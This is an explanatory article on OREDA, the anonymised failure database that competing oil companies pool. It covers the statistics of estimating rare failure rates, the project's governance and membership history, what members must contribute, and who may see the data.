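# OREDA and shared failure databases among competing companies

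## Why competing firms pool failure data

OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data) is a collaboration in which competing oil, gas and other energy companies pool their equipment failure records in one anonymised database. It dates from the early 1980s, and a group of oil companies has run it since 1983. According to OREDA, the first objective was to collect reliability data for safety equipment. The members later widened the scope to include offshore production equipment and, more recently, some onshore equipment. They use the records to estimate how often a compressor or a subsea valve will fail, and use those estimates to judge risks, plan maintenance and decide how many spare parts to keep.

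Competing firms pool failure data mainly because each sees too few dangerous failures to know how often they happen. Well-built equipment seldom fails dangerously, but the firms own similar equipment, so they can estimate the failure rate better from their combined records.

### One valve and the terms that describe it

*Reliability Databases*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory by Rausand, describes a 5-inch gate valve on the pipeline into a pressure vessel. The valve is normally open, and hydraulic pressure holds a steel spring compressed. If the hydraulic pressure is lost, the spring closes the valve. The valve has to close when the pressure in the vessel exceeds 150 bar, and staff test it once a year.

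This valve may leak, close without a command, or fail to close on command. Engineers call these failure modes and count each one separately, because a valve that sticks open endangers the vessel, while one that closes by itself mostly just interrupts production.

Each failure mode has a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Six stuck valves may be a good record or a bad one, depending on the exposure. For a valve that sticks, the usual exposure is hours in service. Hours are the wrong measure for a valve that will not reopen after closing, because that failure is only discovered when someone tries to open it. Rausand's example therefore uses a rate of one such failure per 300 openings, based on the judgement of three people with long experience of the valve type.

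The other rates in the example come from generic data, which is failure data from a wide population of similar items. Analysts use it when an item has little history of its own. The two available generic sources disagree. For "does not close on command", the first gives 3.3 failures per million hours and the second gives 1.2. For unwanted closing, the first gives 3.8 and the second 7.8. Stricter counting in one source can't alone explain both differences, so the analyst has to decide which population is more like the valve in question.

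The choice matters because the rate is a risk parameter, an input to a risk model that calculates how often some harm will occur. Suppose the pressure in the vessel passes 150 bar once in ten years. Nobody notices a stuck valve until the yearly test or a real emergency, so it stays stuck for half a year, or 4,380 hours, on average. The chance of finding it stuck at a random moment is roughly the failure rate times 4,380 hours. At 1.2 failures per million hours, that chance is about 0.5%, and overpressure with no working valve happens about once in 1,900 years, compared with about once in 700 years at 3.3 failures per million hours.

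A stuck valve usually hurts nobody. If the valve stays open when the pressure rises, but an operator cuts the feed by hand in time, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful in a risk model because they begin the way accidents do and are more common. A run of near misses without a burst vessel is evidence about the valve and about how often operators catch the problem. Near misses are also easier to leave out of the records, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt.

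### How little one firm can learn alone

A firm with twenty of these valves needs almost six years to accumulate a million combined hours of service. If none of the valves fails to close in that time, the firm would calculate a failure rate of zero, which no engineer would believe.

The firm can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none during an exposure T is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives λT ≈ 3.0, so for one million hours the 95% upper bound is about 3 failures per million hours. If the true rate were higher, the firm would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Samples with no defects or failures are common enough that a formal standard covers them, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009). The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could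 be 2 per million hours or 0.02, since the firm's record cannot rule out either.

If nine other firms each add a million hours, and the ten firms have had two failures between them, the estimate is 2 divided by 10 million hours, or 0.2 per million hours. The upper bound is the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. At that rate, the expected number of failures in 10 million hours is 6.3, or 0.63 per million hours.

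| Evidence | Estimate (failures per million hours) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, no failures in 1 million hours | 0 | 3.0 |
| One firm, one failure in 1 million hours | 1 | 4.7 |
| Ten firms, two failures in 10 million hours | 0.2 | 0.63 |

If the true rate is 0.2 failures per million hours, about four in five firms with a million hours of data each will see no failure. Roughly one in six will see exactly one and overestimate the rate by a factor of five. Each firm's history is too short for a reliable estimate, even if the firm has made no mistakes.

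The gap can determine whether a design passes. Suppose a regulator requires that overpressure without a working valve occur no more than once in 1,000 years. Using its own bound of 3 failures per million hours, the firm can only show that the event is rarer than once in about 760 years. With the pooled bound, it can show that the event is rarer than once in about 3,600 years. This comparison makes the large assumption that the ten firms' valves are alike.

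If the firm waited instead of sharing, its twenty valves would take 27 years to bring the bound down to 0.63 even if none failed, and old records lose their value as equipment changes. Rausand warns that for fast-moving electronics, generic data at the component level "becomes outdated almost before it is published". Data also goes out of date in slower industries. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which updated the average failure rates for US nuclear plants, typically used data from 2006 to 2020. The previous update had reached back to 1998, but performance had improved and the older years no longer described the plants.

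A firm can combine the pool's figure with its own data by treating the pooled result as a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before one's own observations are added. With a gamma distribution, the usual choice for a failure rate, the firm simply adds its failures and operating hours to the pool's. The pool counts as 2 failures in 10 million hours. If the firm then runs its valves for another million hours and has 3 failures, the new estimate is 5 failures in 11 million hours, or 0.45 per million, compared with 3 per million from the new hours alone.

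That sum gives the pool's history full weight. Three failures in a million hours would be roughly a one-in-a-thousand event at a rate of 0.2, so the analyst might well suspect that this firm's valves differ from everyone else's. The analyst could keep the prior's average at 0.2 but count it as only one million hours of data, and the same three failures would then raise the estimate to 1.6. The weight a pool deserves depends on how much its members differ, which can't be determined from total failures and hours alone.

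In American nuclear power, plants' failure records feed into risk models. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* of motor-driven pumps uses failure reports held by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* cover components generally, including hydraulic valves. They give gamma distributions for hourly failure rates and beta distributions for the probability of failure on demand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these distributions in its risk models of individual plants. Even a national industry can have too little operating experience to estimate some rates. For many initiating events, the upsets that could start an accident, Ma and colleagues had to use data going back more than fifteen years.

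### What can go wrong in a pool

Real firms may not behave like the ten in the example. Some may use the shared data without contributing their own. Members may fear how rivals and courts would use their records. Two firms may record the same kind of event differently, and their equipment may also differ.

Firms are tempted to free-ride because the contributor has to go through maintenance records and code each failure, while others get most of the benefit. A firm that withholds its own million failure-free hours but still reads the results gives up very little. With two failures in the remaining nine million hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.70 per million hours instead of 0.63. If all ten firms reason this way, there is no pool, and a firm with no failures in its own million hours has a bound of 3. OREDA addresses this with a reciprocity rule that makes access depend on contribution.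 Members must supply data of a minimum quality and volume, and a company that joins late pays an entry fee that OREDA says will normally consist of both data and money.

Fear of exposure is harder to deal with. A claimant's lawyer can use a failure record in court and a competitor can use it to win a customer, so manufacturers rarely share them. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another. OREDA relies on anonymisation, the removal of what identifies the company or site behind a record. Each company checks its own data, and a hired project manager then checks them more thoroughly before releasing them to the OREDA database. Anonymisation offers less protection when only a few firms run a given type of equipment, because the others can guess whose valve failed. Fear can also distort the figures even if every company keeps taking part. If the owner of one of the two stuck valves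 leaves it out, the pooled rate falls by half, to 0.1, and nobody can tell from the total that a failure is missing.

Unintentional inconsistencies in recording do similar damage. Firms may disagree on whether a valve that closes in forty seconds instead of twenty counts as "does not close on command", or whether a valve has failed if its hydraulic actuator broke but its body was sound. Their hours still go into the same denominator. A pool therefore needs an agreed taxonomy (the classes into which members sort equipment, failures and causes) and an equipment boundary (what counts as part of an item). The Norwegian power industry's experience suggests that written rules are not enough. It has used a common fault-reporting system, FASIT, since 1995. *Experiences with the FASIT reliability data collection system*, written after four to five years of full-scale use, listed harmonising interpretation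 rules and quality standards between data collectors and companies among the main challenges.

One problem is that the people who fill in the records are not the people who need the failure rates. ISO 14224, the international standard for this kind of data, grew out of OREDA. In a presentation on the standard, Selvik and Isaksen (2016) argued that collectors need proper motivation and competence, and that the benefit should be made more visible to operating and maintenance staff.

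Pooling also assumes that the valves are alike. Suppose both failures in the ten-firm pool came from one firm, whose oil carries sand. That firm's rate is 2 per million hours. The other nine had no failures in 9 million hours, which puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.33. The pooled figure of 0.2 would be ten times too low for the firm with sand and quite possibly too high for the rest. But even if all ten sets of valves were identical, both failures would occur at the same firm one time in ten, so the counts alone are not enough to tell whether sand matters.

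Limiting the comparison to more closely matched equipment brings back the original shortage of data. Selvik and Isaksen note that data for exactly the same equipment and conditions are sparse or nonexistent, while data sets for similar equipment are large. Selvik's *Collection and exchange of reliability data* quotes critics who object that the available data come from equipment under different operating conditions, and that no quality data exist for novel technology.

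Analysts can adjust a generic rate to local conditions, though with a good deal of guesswork. Rausand works through a component with a generic rate of 2.6 failures per million hours under normal offshore conditions. The analyst picks six factors, such as temperature, environment and the frequency of tests and inspections, gives each a weight so that the weights sum to one, and scores the site on each factor: 1 if it is about average, more if it is harsher, less if it is milder. The rate is then multiplied by the weighted average of the scores. For a component 400 metres under water, with a recently changed design, better self-diagnosis and, though tests stay yearly, an inspection only every five years instead of every year, the result is 10.2 per million hours, about four times the generic figure. Most of the increase comes from a score of 10 for being under water. The method does not specify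 how large such a score should be, as Rausand points out. (Statistical methods can instead estimate from the pooled records how much the rate varies between members.)

### The joint industry project

The oil companies set up OREDA as a joint industry project (JIP), an existing kind of arrangement in which several companies fund and steer a project together under a contract, usually with a hired manager. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies industrial equipment and advises on risk, runs many JIPs and has twice been OREDA's project manager. According to DNV's *Joint industry projects*, companies usually form a JIP because the work is too complex or too costly for a single party, or needs knowledge that no one company has.

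DNV's *Collaboration to improve safety* (2015) adds that clients are "very clear" that health, safety and environment are not an area of competition. DNV has a reason to say this because it sells collaborative projects, and the claim applies better to shared guidelines and best practice than to a list of a company's own failures. A more modest claim comes closer to what companies need in order to pool failure data. DNV GL, as the company was then called, said of a project on ageing offshore installations that the format allows open discussion "without endangering reputation or regulatory relationships".

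A contract can settle who pays for a data pool and who may see the data, but it cannot ensure that maintenance crews code a stuck valve correctly or that the members' valves are alike. The questions to ask about any such pool, whether its members drill wells, run banks or develop AI systems, are therefore who contributes, who sees what, who checks the data, and whether the pool produces a usable failure rate.

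## How OREDA is run and why it has lasted

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which at the time regulated safety on Norway's offshore fields, started OREDA in 1981. Oil companies took it over two years later and have run it ever since in phases of two to four years, never with more than eleven members. In 2023 they set up a British not-for-profit company to hold it.

### From a regulator's project to an oil companies' pool

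Before 1985, there was no authenticated source of failure data for offshore installations, so risk analysts borrowed figures from onshore petroleum plants and other industries, according to *Status of the OREDA Project* (Leroy, 1986). Leroy worked for the French oil company Total, now TotalEnergies, which is still a member of OREDA.

Norway had also recently had two serious offshore accidents. A well on the Bravo platform in the Ekofisk field blew out in April 1977, and in March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized, killing 123 people. Rausand (2017), in *The RAMS group*, a history of reliability researchers in Trondheim, describes a large safety research programme that followed the Bravo blowout. Oil companies had to pay for part of it to get a licence to operate a field. It is reasonable to guess that the same pressure produced OREDA, but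 Rausand does not mention it. The idea of a databank was slightly older than the Directorate's project. Leroy cites a paper on a reliability data bank for offshore installations that Alfsen, Gjerstad and Moss gave at a conference in April 1980, probably too soon after the Kielland accident to be a response to it.

The eight companies in the first phase compiled a handbook from failure and repair records already in their files, according to Gjerstad's *OREDA* (1985). It covered about 150 items, many of them found only on offshore drilling and production installations. For each item, one table described its purpose and working conditions, and another set out its failures against time in service. Using existing records let the companies publish something useful before they had a common guideline for collecting data. That guideline came in the second phase, along with software for storing and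 analysing the records.

| Phase | Years | Members | Some of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1981–84 | 8 | First handbook |
| II | 1985–88 | 7 | Guideline for data collection; first software |
| III | 1989–92 | 10 | Second handbook; cooperation with vendors begins |
| III–IV | 1993 | 10 | Cost-benefit study; push for an ISO standard |
| IV | 1994–96 | 10 | First data on preventive maintenance |
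| V | 1997–99 | 10–11 | Third handbook; first edition of ISO 14224 |
| VI | 2000–01 | 10 | Cooperation with subsea manufacturers |
| VII | 2002–03 | 8 | Fourth handbook |
| VIII | 2004–05 | 9 | Work on the second edition of ISO 14224 |
| IX | 2006–08 | 9 | Second edition of ISO 14224 |
| X | 2009–11 | 8–10 | Fifth handbook; new analysis software |
| XI | 2012–14 | 8–10 | Quality check of the existing database |
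| XII | 2015–17 | 8 | Online shop |
| XIII | 2018–20 | 7 | Online access to the database |
| XIV | 2021–23 | 7 (in 2022) | Move to a web application |
| XV | 2024–26 | 5 or 6 (in 2026) | Extension to lower-carbon equipment |

The member numbers up to 2020 come from OREDA. The 2022 number comes from *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA®)* (Clavé, 2022), a talk by the TotalEnergies reliability specialist who then chaired the steering committee. Membership peaked in the late 1990s, and mergers may explain part of the later fall, since Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 and Conoco with Phillips in 2002.

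Clavé dated OREDA's founding to 1981 in that talk, but to 1983 in an earlier one, *Offshore & Onshore Reliability Data (OREDA) Collection* (Clavé, 2017). Presumably, 1981 is when the regulator started OREDA and 1983 is when the companies took it over.

### Who decides what

The member companies control OREDA through a steering committee, to which each sends one representative and a deputy. The committee met twice a year in 2017, but by 2022 it was meeting every month by video and twice a year in person, according to Clavé. Work groups handle technical questions. In 2017 there were three, for subsea equipment, methods and downstream equipment (such as that in refineries), and each met twice a year. Clavé's 2022 talk presented the downstream group as part of a new organisation still to come, so the group had not run continuously. In 2026 OREDA named leads only for the subsea and methods groups.

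OREDA has so few members that most of their representatives hold an office. Of the five listed on its website in 2026, one was chairman, one was deputy chair, and two led the work groups. The chairman has come from TotalEnergies (formerly Total) since at least 2018.

At the start of each phase, the companies and the project manager choose which equipment to cover, which is their most important recurring decision. They also consider requests from database users and from three makers of subsea equipment, which are associate members. These suppliers can therefore influence what OREDA studies, but only the company members have seats on the steering committee. Some energy companies also started as associates. OREDA lists Gassco, which operates Norway's gas pipelines, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, as new associated members in the 2000s and around 2010, and both later became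 full members. According to OREDA's *Offshore & onshore reliability data*, the existing members decide the exact cost of joining unanimously. Each of them can therefore veto the terms for a newcomer.

A hired project manager does the daily work, including the budget, legal and commercial matters, and the second check of the data. DNV managed the first two phases, and SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, managed the next seven. DNV took over again in about 2009 and stayed until the end of 2023. OPRAL Ltd., a smaller firm, has managed the project since then.

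The members also hired Satodev, a French developer, to build the software under the project manager's direction, and this work has gone less smoothly. In *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection*, Eisinger and Clavé (2018) expected a first version of the online database in early 2019, but DNV GL did not announce that it was live until October 2020. Two years later Clavé reported recurring connection problems and warned that standard laptops would soon be unable to download and handle the database. The members planned to replace the desktop program with a web application in January 2023.

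Until the end of 2023, DNV managed the project, checked the data that companies submitted, and sold outsiders access to part of the database through Veracity, its online marketplace. Another firm now manages the project, but OREDA still depends on DNV for sales because DNV still runs Veracity.

### A company since 2023

OREDA became a private company limited by guarantee on 24 November 2023, according to *Company Overview for OREDA (15306943)* in Companies House, the British company register. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members who promise to pay a fixed sum, usually a token one, if it closes with debts. OREDA's own timeline, however, places the formation in phase XV, which began about five weeks after the registration, in January 2024.

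The directors are employees of the member companies. They make the high-level decisions and delegate most operations to the project manager. CorpSignals' *Oreda*, a page compiled from public filings, shows six directors and lists managers living in Britain, Brazil, Norway and France, where BP, Petrobras, Equinor, Gassco and TotalEnergies have offices.

OREDA does not explain why the members wanted a company, but the timing suggests they were preparing for a change of manager. DNV's time as manager ended a few weeks after the registration. A joint industry project has no legal existence of its own, so somebody else, often the manager, has to sign agreements and hold the money. A company can sign its own agreements and keep them when the manager changes.

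OREDA's income comes from membership fees and from outsiders who subscribe through Veracity. The money pays for hosting and maintaining the database, improving the software and hiring the manager. OREDA describes the annual membership fee as nominal and does not publish the amount. In 2026 a single outside user paid about £305 a year for either the topside data (equipment above the water) or the subsea data, and £505 for both. A hundred users at the higher price would bring in £50,500, before deducting any share DNV keeps. That might not pay for one full-time engineer, so membership fees probably cover most of the cost unless there are many more subscribers.

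The company itself holds very little. CorpSignals classes it as a micro-company and reports current assets of £4,036, apparently from the accounts to the end of 2025, but warns that its figures may be inaccurate. If the figure is right, it suggests that OREDA had no reserve to keep it running if several members stopped paying in the same year, though it doesn't show how much money passed through the company during the year. Most of what the members contribute never appears in the accounts, because they use their own staff or contractors to collect the data.

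Phase XV ends this month, December 2026, and OREDA's website does not mention a phase XVI. The company itself has no end date, and it appeared to operate as usual this year, updating its subscription prices in March and appointing a new company secretary in June. The members could continue under a new phase or drop phases altogether, but they have not said publicly which they intend.

### Departures and slow growth

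Several of the largest oil companies have left. The sixth handbook, OREDA (2015), had nine publishers: BP, ConocoPhillips, Eni, Gassco, GdF Suez, Petrobras, Shell, Statoil and Total. ExxonMobil, an earlier participant, was not among them. ConocoPhillips was not among the eight members that Clavé listed in March 2017, and Shell had left by May 2018. GdF Suez, by then called Engie, disappeared from the member list between 2018 and 2022.

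OREDA has found few replacements. By December 2022 MODEC, which operates floating production vessels, had joined through its Brazilian subsidiary, and Clavé spoke of new members joining. But MODEC was not on OREDA's list of participants in early 2026, which had six companies: Petrobras, Eni, BP, Equinor (formerly Statoil), Gassco and TotalEnergies. A later page lists representatives of only five, with nobody from Eni. Eni may have left, or its seat may have been vacant.

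Shell, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil do not seem to have explained publicly why they left. They may have left because the biggest companies have the most operating hours of their own and so gain least from a pool. That fits the statistics of rare failures, but BP and TotalEnergies are also very large and have stayed. Cost is another possible reason, since oil prices collapsed in 2014 and companies were cutting spending when ConocoPhillips and Shell disappeared from the lists. Each departure makes membership less attractive to the remaining companies, which lose a source of new data and have to share the fixed costs among fewer members.

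The database has also grown slowly. Clavé reported about 18,000 topside units and 2,500 subsea units in March 2017, and about 18,500 and 3,000 in December 2022. Topside equipment therefore grew by less than 3% in almost six years, while subsea equipment grew by a fifth. Failure records increased somewhat faster. DNV GL's *OREDA goes digital with new collaboration to improve accessibility and efficiency* (2019) gave a total of just over 41,000 in May 2019, and the company reported 43,000 in October 2020, when there were still about 18,000 equipment units.

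These counts make a long-term trend hard to see. By 1996 the project had gathered records on about 24,000 pieces of equipment, more than the database held twenty years later. A count after phase XIV gives over 20,500 topside units but only about 40,500 failures, fewer than in 2020. OREDA may have removed old or poor records, or changed what it counts as a unit. The number of units is also a weak measure of how much members can learn from the pool, because it leaves out how long each unit was observed.

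### Why OREDA has survived

Usefulness to engineers is the explanation for OREDA's survival with the most direct evidence, because members have written much more about why they want the data than about why the organisation works. The best evidence comes from Total. In 2014 the company owed OREDA data and would have had to leave if it failed to deliver. Its managers decided to stay and gave staff two years to build an internal process for collecting the records.

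Clavé, who was deputy chairman of OREDA's steering committee, listed Total's reasons for taking part in 2017. OREDA was the company's main source of reliability data for predicting how much of the time a facility could produce and for studying safety systems, such as those that shut off a pipeline before the pressure gets too high. Total could compare its equipment with the whole pool, use OREDA's software for its internal database and talk regularly to reliability specialists at other oil companies. Its maintenance teams consulted the failure rates when choosing between equipment models, and its safety staff used them in risk analyses. Clavé had an interest in making OREDA look valuable, but Total did spend staff time and money to stay in it.

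Eisinger and Clavé, then OREDA's project manager and chairman, gave a blunter reason in 2018: "No real good alternatives." A rival pool would have to start without OREDA's decades of records, and a company that leaves loses access to them. Both are reasons to stay, although Shell still left.

The regulator's push explains why OREDA began better than why it has lasted. The Directorate handed over control after two years, and OREDA does not describe membership as a legal duty. Norwegian pressure is also unlikely to be why Petrobras or MODEC's Brazilian subsidiary joined. The regulator's pressure may have mattered most in 1981, when someone had to bring eight competitors together before there was a database to attract them.

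Fixed phases probably helped OREDA last, though this is an inference from how they work. A company commits for about three years and knows at the start which equipment the phase will cover. If priorities change, members can choose different equipment for the next phase, as they did when they turned towards subsea equipment around 2000. The end of a phase is also a convenient time for a company to leave. Shell disappeared from the membership lists around the end of phase XII, and the remaining members started phase XIII without it.

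A small group can more easily hold monthly meetings and reach unanimous decisions, and with seven members everyone notices who has not delivered. But OREDA does not seem to have stayed small on purpose, since it invites applications and tells prospective members that each company's costs fall as more join. It may have stayed small because few companies have enough equipment and good enough maintenance records to meet the conditions.

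The companies also needed a manager they could all trust with records that still had their names on them. DNV GL called itself an "independent, neutral partner" when it announced the online database in 2019, and Clavé praised more than ten years of a "win-win" relationship in the same press release, but neither was a disinterested judge. OREDA's three changes of manager are stronger evidence. It continued after each one, so its survival cannot have depended on one firm's reputation. It may still depend on having an outside manager, but OREDA has never tried to run without one.

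Finally, OREDA gave its members a part in writing the industry's standards. They began promoting their approach as an ISO standard in 1993, and many national delegates working on ISO 14224 have also been company representatives to OREDA. (OREDA's pages refer to editions of the standard from 1999, 2006 and 2016.) OREDA's *Standards & publications* also claims a foundational role in two related ISO documents. This influence gives engineers a reason to take part, and a company that already follows ISO 14224 can contribute data with less conversion. But any company can buy the standard and use it without joining the pool. Shell co-hosted the March 2017 seminar on reliability standards where Clavé listed it as an OREDA member, but about a year later it was no longer listed.

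## What OREDA members must contribute and who may see the data

OREDA's members get access mainly by contributing failure records. Each company submits data from its own equipment every year and can then search the data from all the other members. Manufacturers and paying subscribers see less, and subscribers cannot trace a failure rate back to the companies that supplied the data.

### What a member owes

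Members choose the equipment for each phase and can narrow it to a range of power ratings. OREDA expects every member to follow its guidelines for collecting data and to meet a minimum quality and volume. The companies collect the records themselves or hire specialised contractors, and some have written software that takes them straight from their maintenance systems. The guidelines are an internal document, but ISO 14224 describes the approach in detail.

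OREDA uses a value model, redefined for each phase, to compare deliveries of different equipment against the minimum volume. The model rates some equipment types as more valuable to the pool than others. If all types counted equally, a company could meet its obligation with smoke detectors, which take much less work to document than gas turbines. Members can express the size of a delivery in years of commitment, the number of years' worth of obligations it would cover. The model's weights are not public.

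A company that joins late must contribute both data and money to make up for the years it missed. This entry fee, which OREDA calls a Late Fee, is added to the yearly membership fee and gives the company access to the data, software and other results that members already have. Without it, the cheapest option for a company would be to let others collect data for ten years and then join.

An applicant also has to describe its operations and available reliability data to the project manager, who checks whether the data would suit the database. A company with sparse maintenance records can't become a full member just by paying. This requirement protects the quality of the pooled data, but if companies that keep poor records also tend to maintain their equipment poorly, it may exclude some of the equipment that fails most.

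### How Total worked off its debt

Total's membership was at risk in 2014 because it owed data to Statoil, which had delivered a data set on Total's behalf for phase XI (2012–14) under an agreement between the two companies and OREDA. For phase XII (2015–17), Total had to deliver its own data and also compensate Statoil with data. Clavé explained in his 2017 talk that if Total failed to do either, it would lose its membership and its access to the data from both phases.

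Total's managers asked for a data set worth at least six years of commitment, probably three for phase XII and three for the phase that Statoil had covered.

Total chose only a few equipment types, so that it had fewer people to deal with, and favored those that the value model rated highly. It worked with the subsidiaries that were best at maintenance and reporting, and asked everyone involved to commit to a plan that managers had already approved.

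The topside data covered 36 turbo-machines (14 compressors and 22 electricity generators), all driven by gas turbines. The subsea data covered about 100 Christmas trees, the valve assemblies on top of wells. The records for both groups spanned four years on average. Staff filled in about 170 spreadsheets, one per item. Total seems to have counted each turbine separately from the machine it drove, which gives 72 topside items plus the trees. A trainee then wrote a program to convert the spreadsheets into a single file that OREDA's software could import.

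The resulting data set counted as 12 years of commitment, twice the target. That is about 14 items per year, although turbines and trees may have counted very differently. Clavé gave the figure in March 2017, some months before the subsea data were due under the plan, so part of the data set may still have needed checking. OREDA evidently received enough of the data it was owed, because Total was still a member a year later.

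Total planned to spend 72 working days on the work in 2015 and another 72 in 2016, plus about €20,000 on visits to subsidiaries, which was little for a company of its size. The true totals were probably higher, since these figures may leave out the trainee and the subsidiaries' own staff. Still, Total had come close to losing its membership over a job it expected to take less than one person's working year. It had lacked a way to find the records and put them into OREDA's format. The spreadsheets were only a stopgap, and Clavé did not think they would work for all equipment types. Even for these few types, Total had found it hard to supply all the technical details that ISO 14224 requires and to analyse every failure, including minor ones.

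Total's way of meeting its obligation was sensible, but it may have skewed the pooled data. Equipment at the best-run subsidiaries may fail less often, which would make the failure rates look too low. Better reporting has the opposite effect, because careful staff record failures that others miss. If the data Statoil supplied for Total came from Statoil's own equipment, OREDA received the volume it was due but learned less about how failure rates differ between companies.

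### Who may see the data

OREDA offers four kinds of access.

| Who | What they may see | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | The whole database, with all search filters | Regular data deliveries and a yearly fee |
| Contractors working for a member | Up to the whole database, temporarily | Confidentiality agreement; use only for that member |
| Associate members (manufacturers) | A subset, and feedback on their own equipment | Cooperation agreement with the members |
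| Subscribers | A defined subset, in the format of the old handbooks | Yearly subscription, for single users or whole companies |

Contractors need access because oil companies hire engineering firms and consultants to do much of their design and risk analysis. An engineer who looks up subsea valve failures for BP is not allowed to use the data later for a client outside OREDA. This rule is presumably hard to enforce, since the engineer will remember roughly how often the valves failed.

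For manufacturers, the main attraction is learning how their equipment performs after it is sold. OREDA's *Associate members* offers them a comparison of their equipment with the industry standard, the internal guidelines, more search filters than a subscriber gets, and access for any number of employees. The members hope to get more reliable equipment in return. They may also use what they learn together to set minimum standards for the equipment they buy, so a supplier can help its customers decide what to require of it. OREDA has formally cooperated in this way with Aker Solutions, FMC Technologies, GE and OneSubsea, which all supplied subsea systems.

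Regulators are not on the list, even though a regulator started the project. A regulator that wanted to check a failure rate in a company's risk analysis would apparently have to subscribe like anyone else or ask a member for help.

OREDA lets people use and cite its data only while they have access to the database, or once they have been without access for ten years. An engineer who looks up a pump's failure rate and lets the subscription lapse at the end of 2026 cannot use or cite that figure until the end of 2036.

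OREDA does not explain this restriction, but the restriction supports the reciprocity rule because a company could otherwise join for one phase, copy everything and leave. It is awkward for safety work, though, because a risk analysis may stay in use for as long as a platform operates, and reviewers need to know where its figures came from. Read literally, the restriction would stop the analyst from citing those figures for ten years unless somebody kept paying. By the time the analyst could use them again, they may describe equipment that nobody installs any more.

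### From handbooks to OREDA@Cloud

For most of OREDA's history, outsiders had to rely on printed handbooks. OREDA published six of them, in 1984, 1992, 1997, 2002, 2009 and 2015, and sold the first five in more than 50 countries. The sixth had one volume for topside equipment and one for subsea. According to Eisinger and Clavé, it covered 25 classes of equipment, with failure rates, failure modes and repair times. Members could look up at least a dozen more classes in the database, including cranes, switchgear and fire water systems.

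According to SINTEF's *OREDA Handbook*, the first part of each volume explained how the compilers had estimated the failure rates, but only the participating companies could use the database containing the source data.

The figures were also old by the time they appeared. The sixth handbook, OREDA (2015), used data collected between 2000 and 2009, and some of its topside data had already appeared in the previous edition. The problem was worse for topside equipment in that edition, from 2009, because the members had been concentrating on subsea equipment. They had few new topside records to publish, so they reused data from the 2002 handbook. OREDA's breakdown shows that all 131 compressors and all 88 gas turbines came from phases that ran between 1993 and 1999, and only 52 of the 212 pumps were new. The equipment that members choose to study in one phase therefore affects what the public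 can learn years later.

OREDA@Cloud, the online service that opened in October 2020, has replaced the handbooks. Clavé's description of it as the "new digital handbook" is fair, because subscribers see selected data from recent phases, arranged much as in the books, and can filter it. The data is also somewhat fresher. Subscribers received the records from phase XIII (2018–20) in 2024, about four years after the phase ended, whereas the newest data in the 2015 handbook was about six years old when the book came out.

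But subscribers only rent the data. OREDA sold the two volumes of the 2015 handbook together for 6,000 Norwegian kroner, roughly what one user now pays for a year's access to both data sets. Buyers could keep the books, and libraries could lend them (Texas A&M University's library has a set). Ten years of online access for one user would cost about £5,000 at the 2026 price, and anyone who stopped paying would have to wait ten years to use the figures again.

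The online service is better for an engineer who needs recent data every week, but worse for someone who needs one failure rate for one study or wants to check another person's calculation. OREDA can't sell subscriptions directly in some countries, and advises buyers there to go through an affiliate or office in a country where it can.

### What anonymisation hides

OREDA records its data by owner and installation. The owner's name is removed before the records enter the shared database, so members can search one another's failures without seeing whose they were. The project manager, which was DNV for many years, knows which company each record came from.

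The manufacturer's name stays in the record because members use the database to compare makes and models before they buy. OREDA therefore protects the company that owned a failed valve but not the company that made it. Oil companies can accept this because they compete to find and sell oil and gas, not to sell valves. A pool run by valve makers would have to either hide the manufacturers' names, which OREDA's members find useful, or persuade its own members to reveal their products' faults to rivals.

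In such a small group, a member can often guess who owns a record by excluding its own and comparing the dates, operating conditions and technical descriptions in the rest. Public talks give further clues. According to Clavé's slides, Total collected data on 22 generators driven by gas turbines for phase XII, so a member who has read them could make a good guess at which of that phase's records are Total's.

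The members seem to accept this. They are all exposed in the same way, and oil companies often own fields jointly, so some will already have heard about the failures. Anonymisation probably matters more for keeping names from outsiders, such as journalists and claimants' lawyers, who have no records of their own to subtract.

It also prevents outsiders from checking whether a failure rate is representative. Total's 36 gas turbines would have made up about two-fifths of the 88 in the 2009 handbook. If one company supplied that much of an equipment class and chose its best-run sites, the published rate would largely describe those sites. Readers couldn't tell, because they can't see how many records each owner supplied.

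A dispute over solenoid valves, which use an electromagnet to open or close, shows how this can matter. *OREDA Data vs. FMEDA Data*, by exida, a company that sells reliability analysis, answers someone who asked why OREDA's failure rate was higher than the one exida had calculated for a particular manufacturer's valve. exida calculates such rates from the product's design. It replied that OREDA mixes good and bad designs and also counts failures caused by poor maintenance at the site, which exida leaves out of its product figures. exida knew that OREDA counts these failures because someone had mentioned it at a symposium in Norway.

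The company has an interest in defending its lower figure, though both reasons are plausible. An OREDA member could count the failures in the valve records that came from maintenance errors. Handbook readers have only summary tables of what went wrong, so they would have to rely on someone else's count.

This is hard to reconcile with the rules for safety systems. IEC 61511, an international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires reliability data to be "credible, traceable, documented and justified" and to come from similar devices in a similar operating environment. An analyst who uses OREDA@Cloud can say which equipment class a failure rate came from, but can't trace it back to the installations where the failures happened. OREDA's reputation seems to partly make up for this. Eisinger and Clavé gave wide recognition and credibility as reasons to use the data.

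SINTEF, OREDA's former manager, has tried to make its own failure data easier to trace. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) draws mainly on records from 54 oil and gas facilities run by seven operators, nearly all in Norway. Equipment experts and operating staff classified some thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders by hand. For each type of equipment, the handbook lists the data sources behind the failure rate and discusses how uncertain the rate is. Readers still can't inspect the work orders, but they can see much more of how SINTEF arrived at the failure rates.

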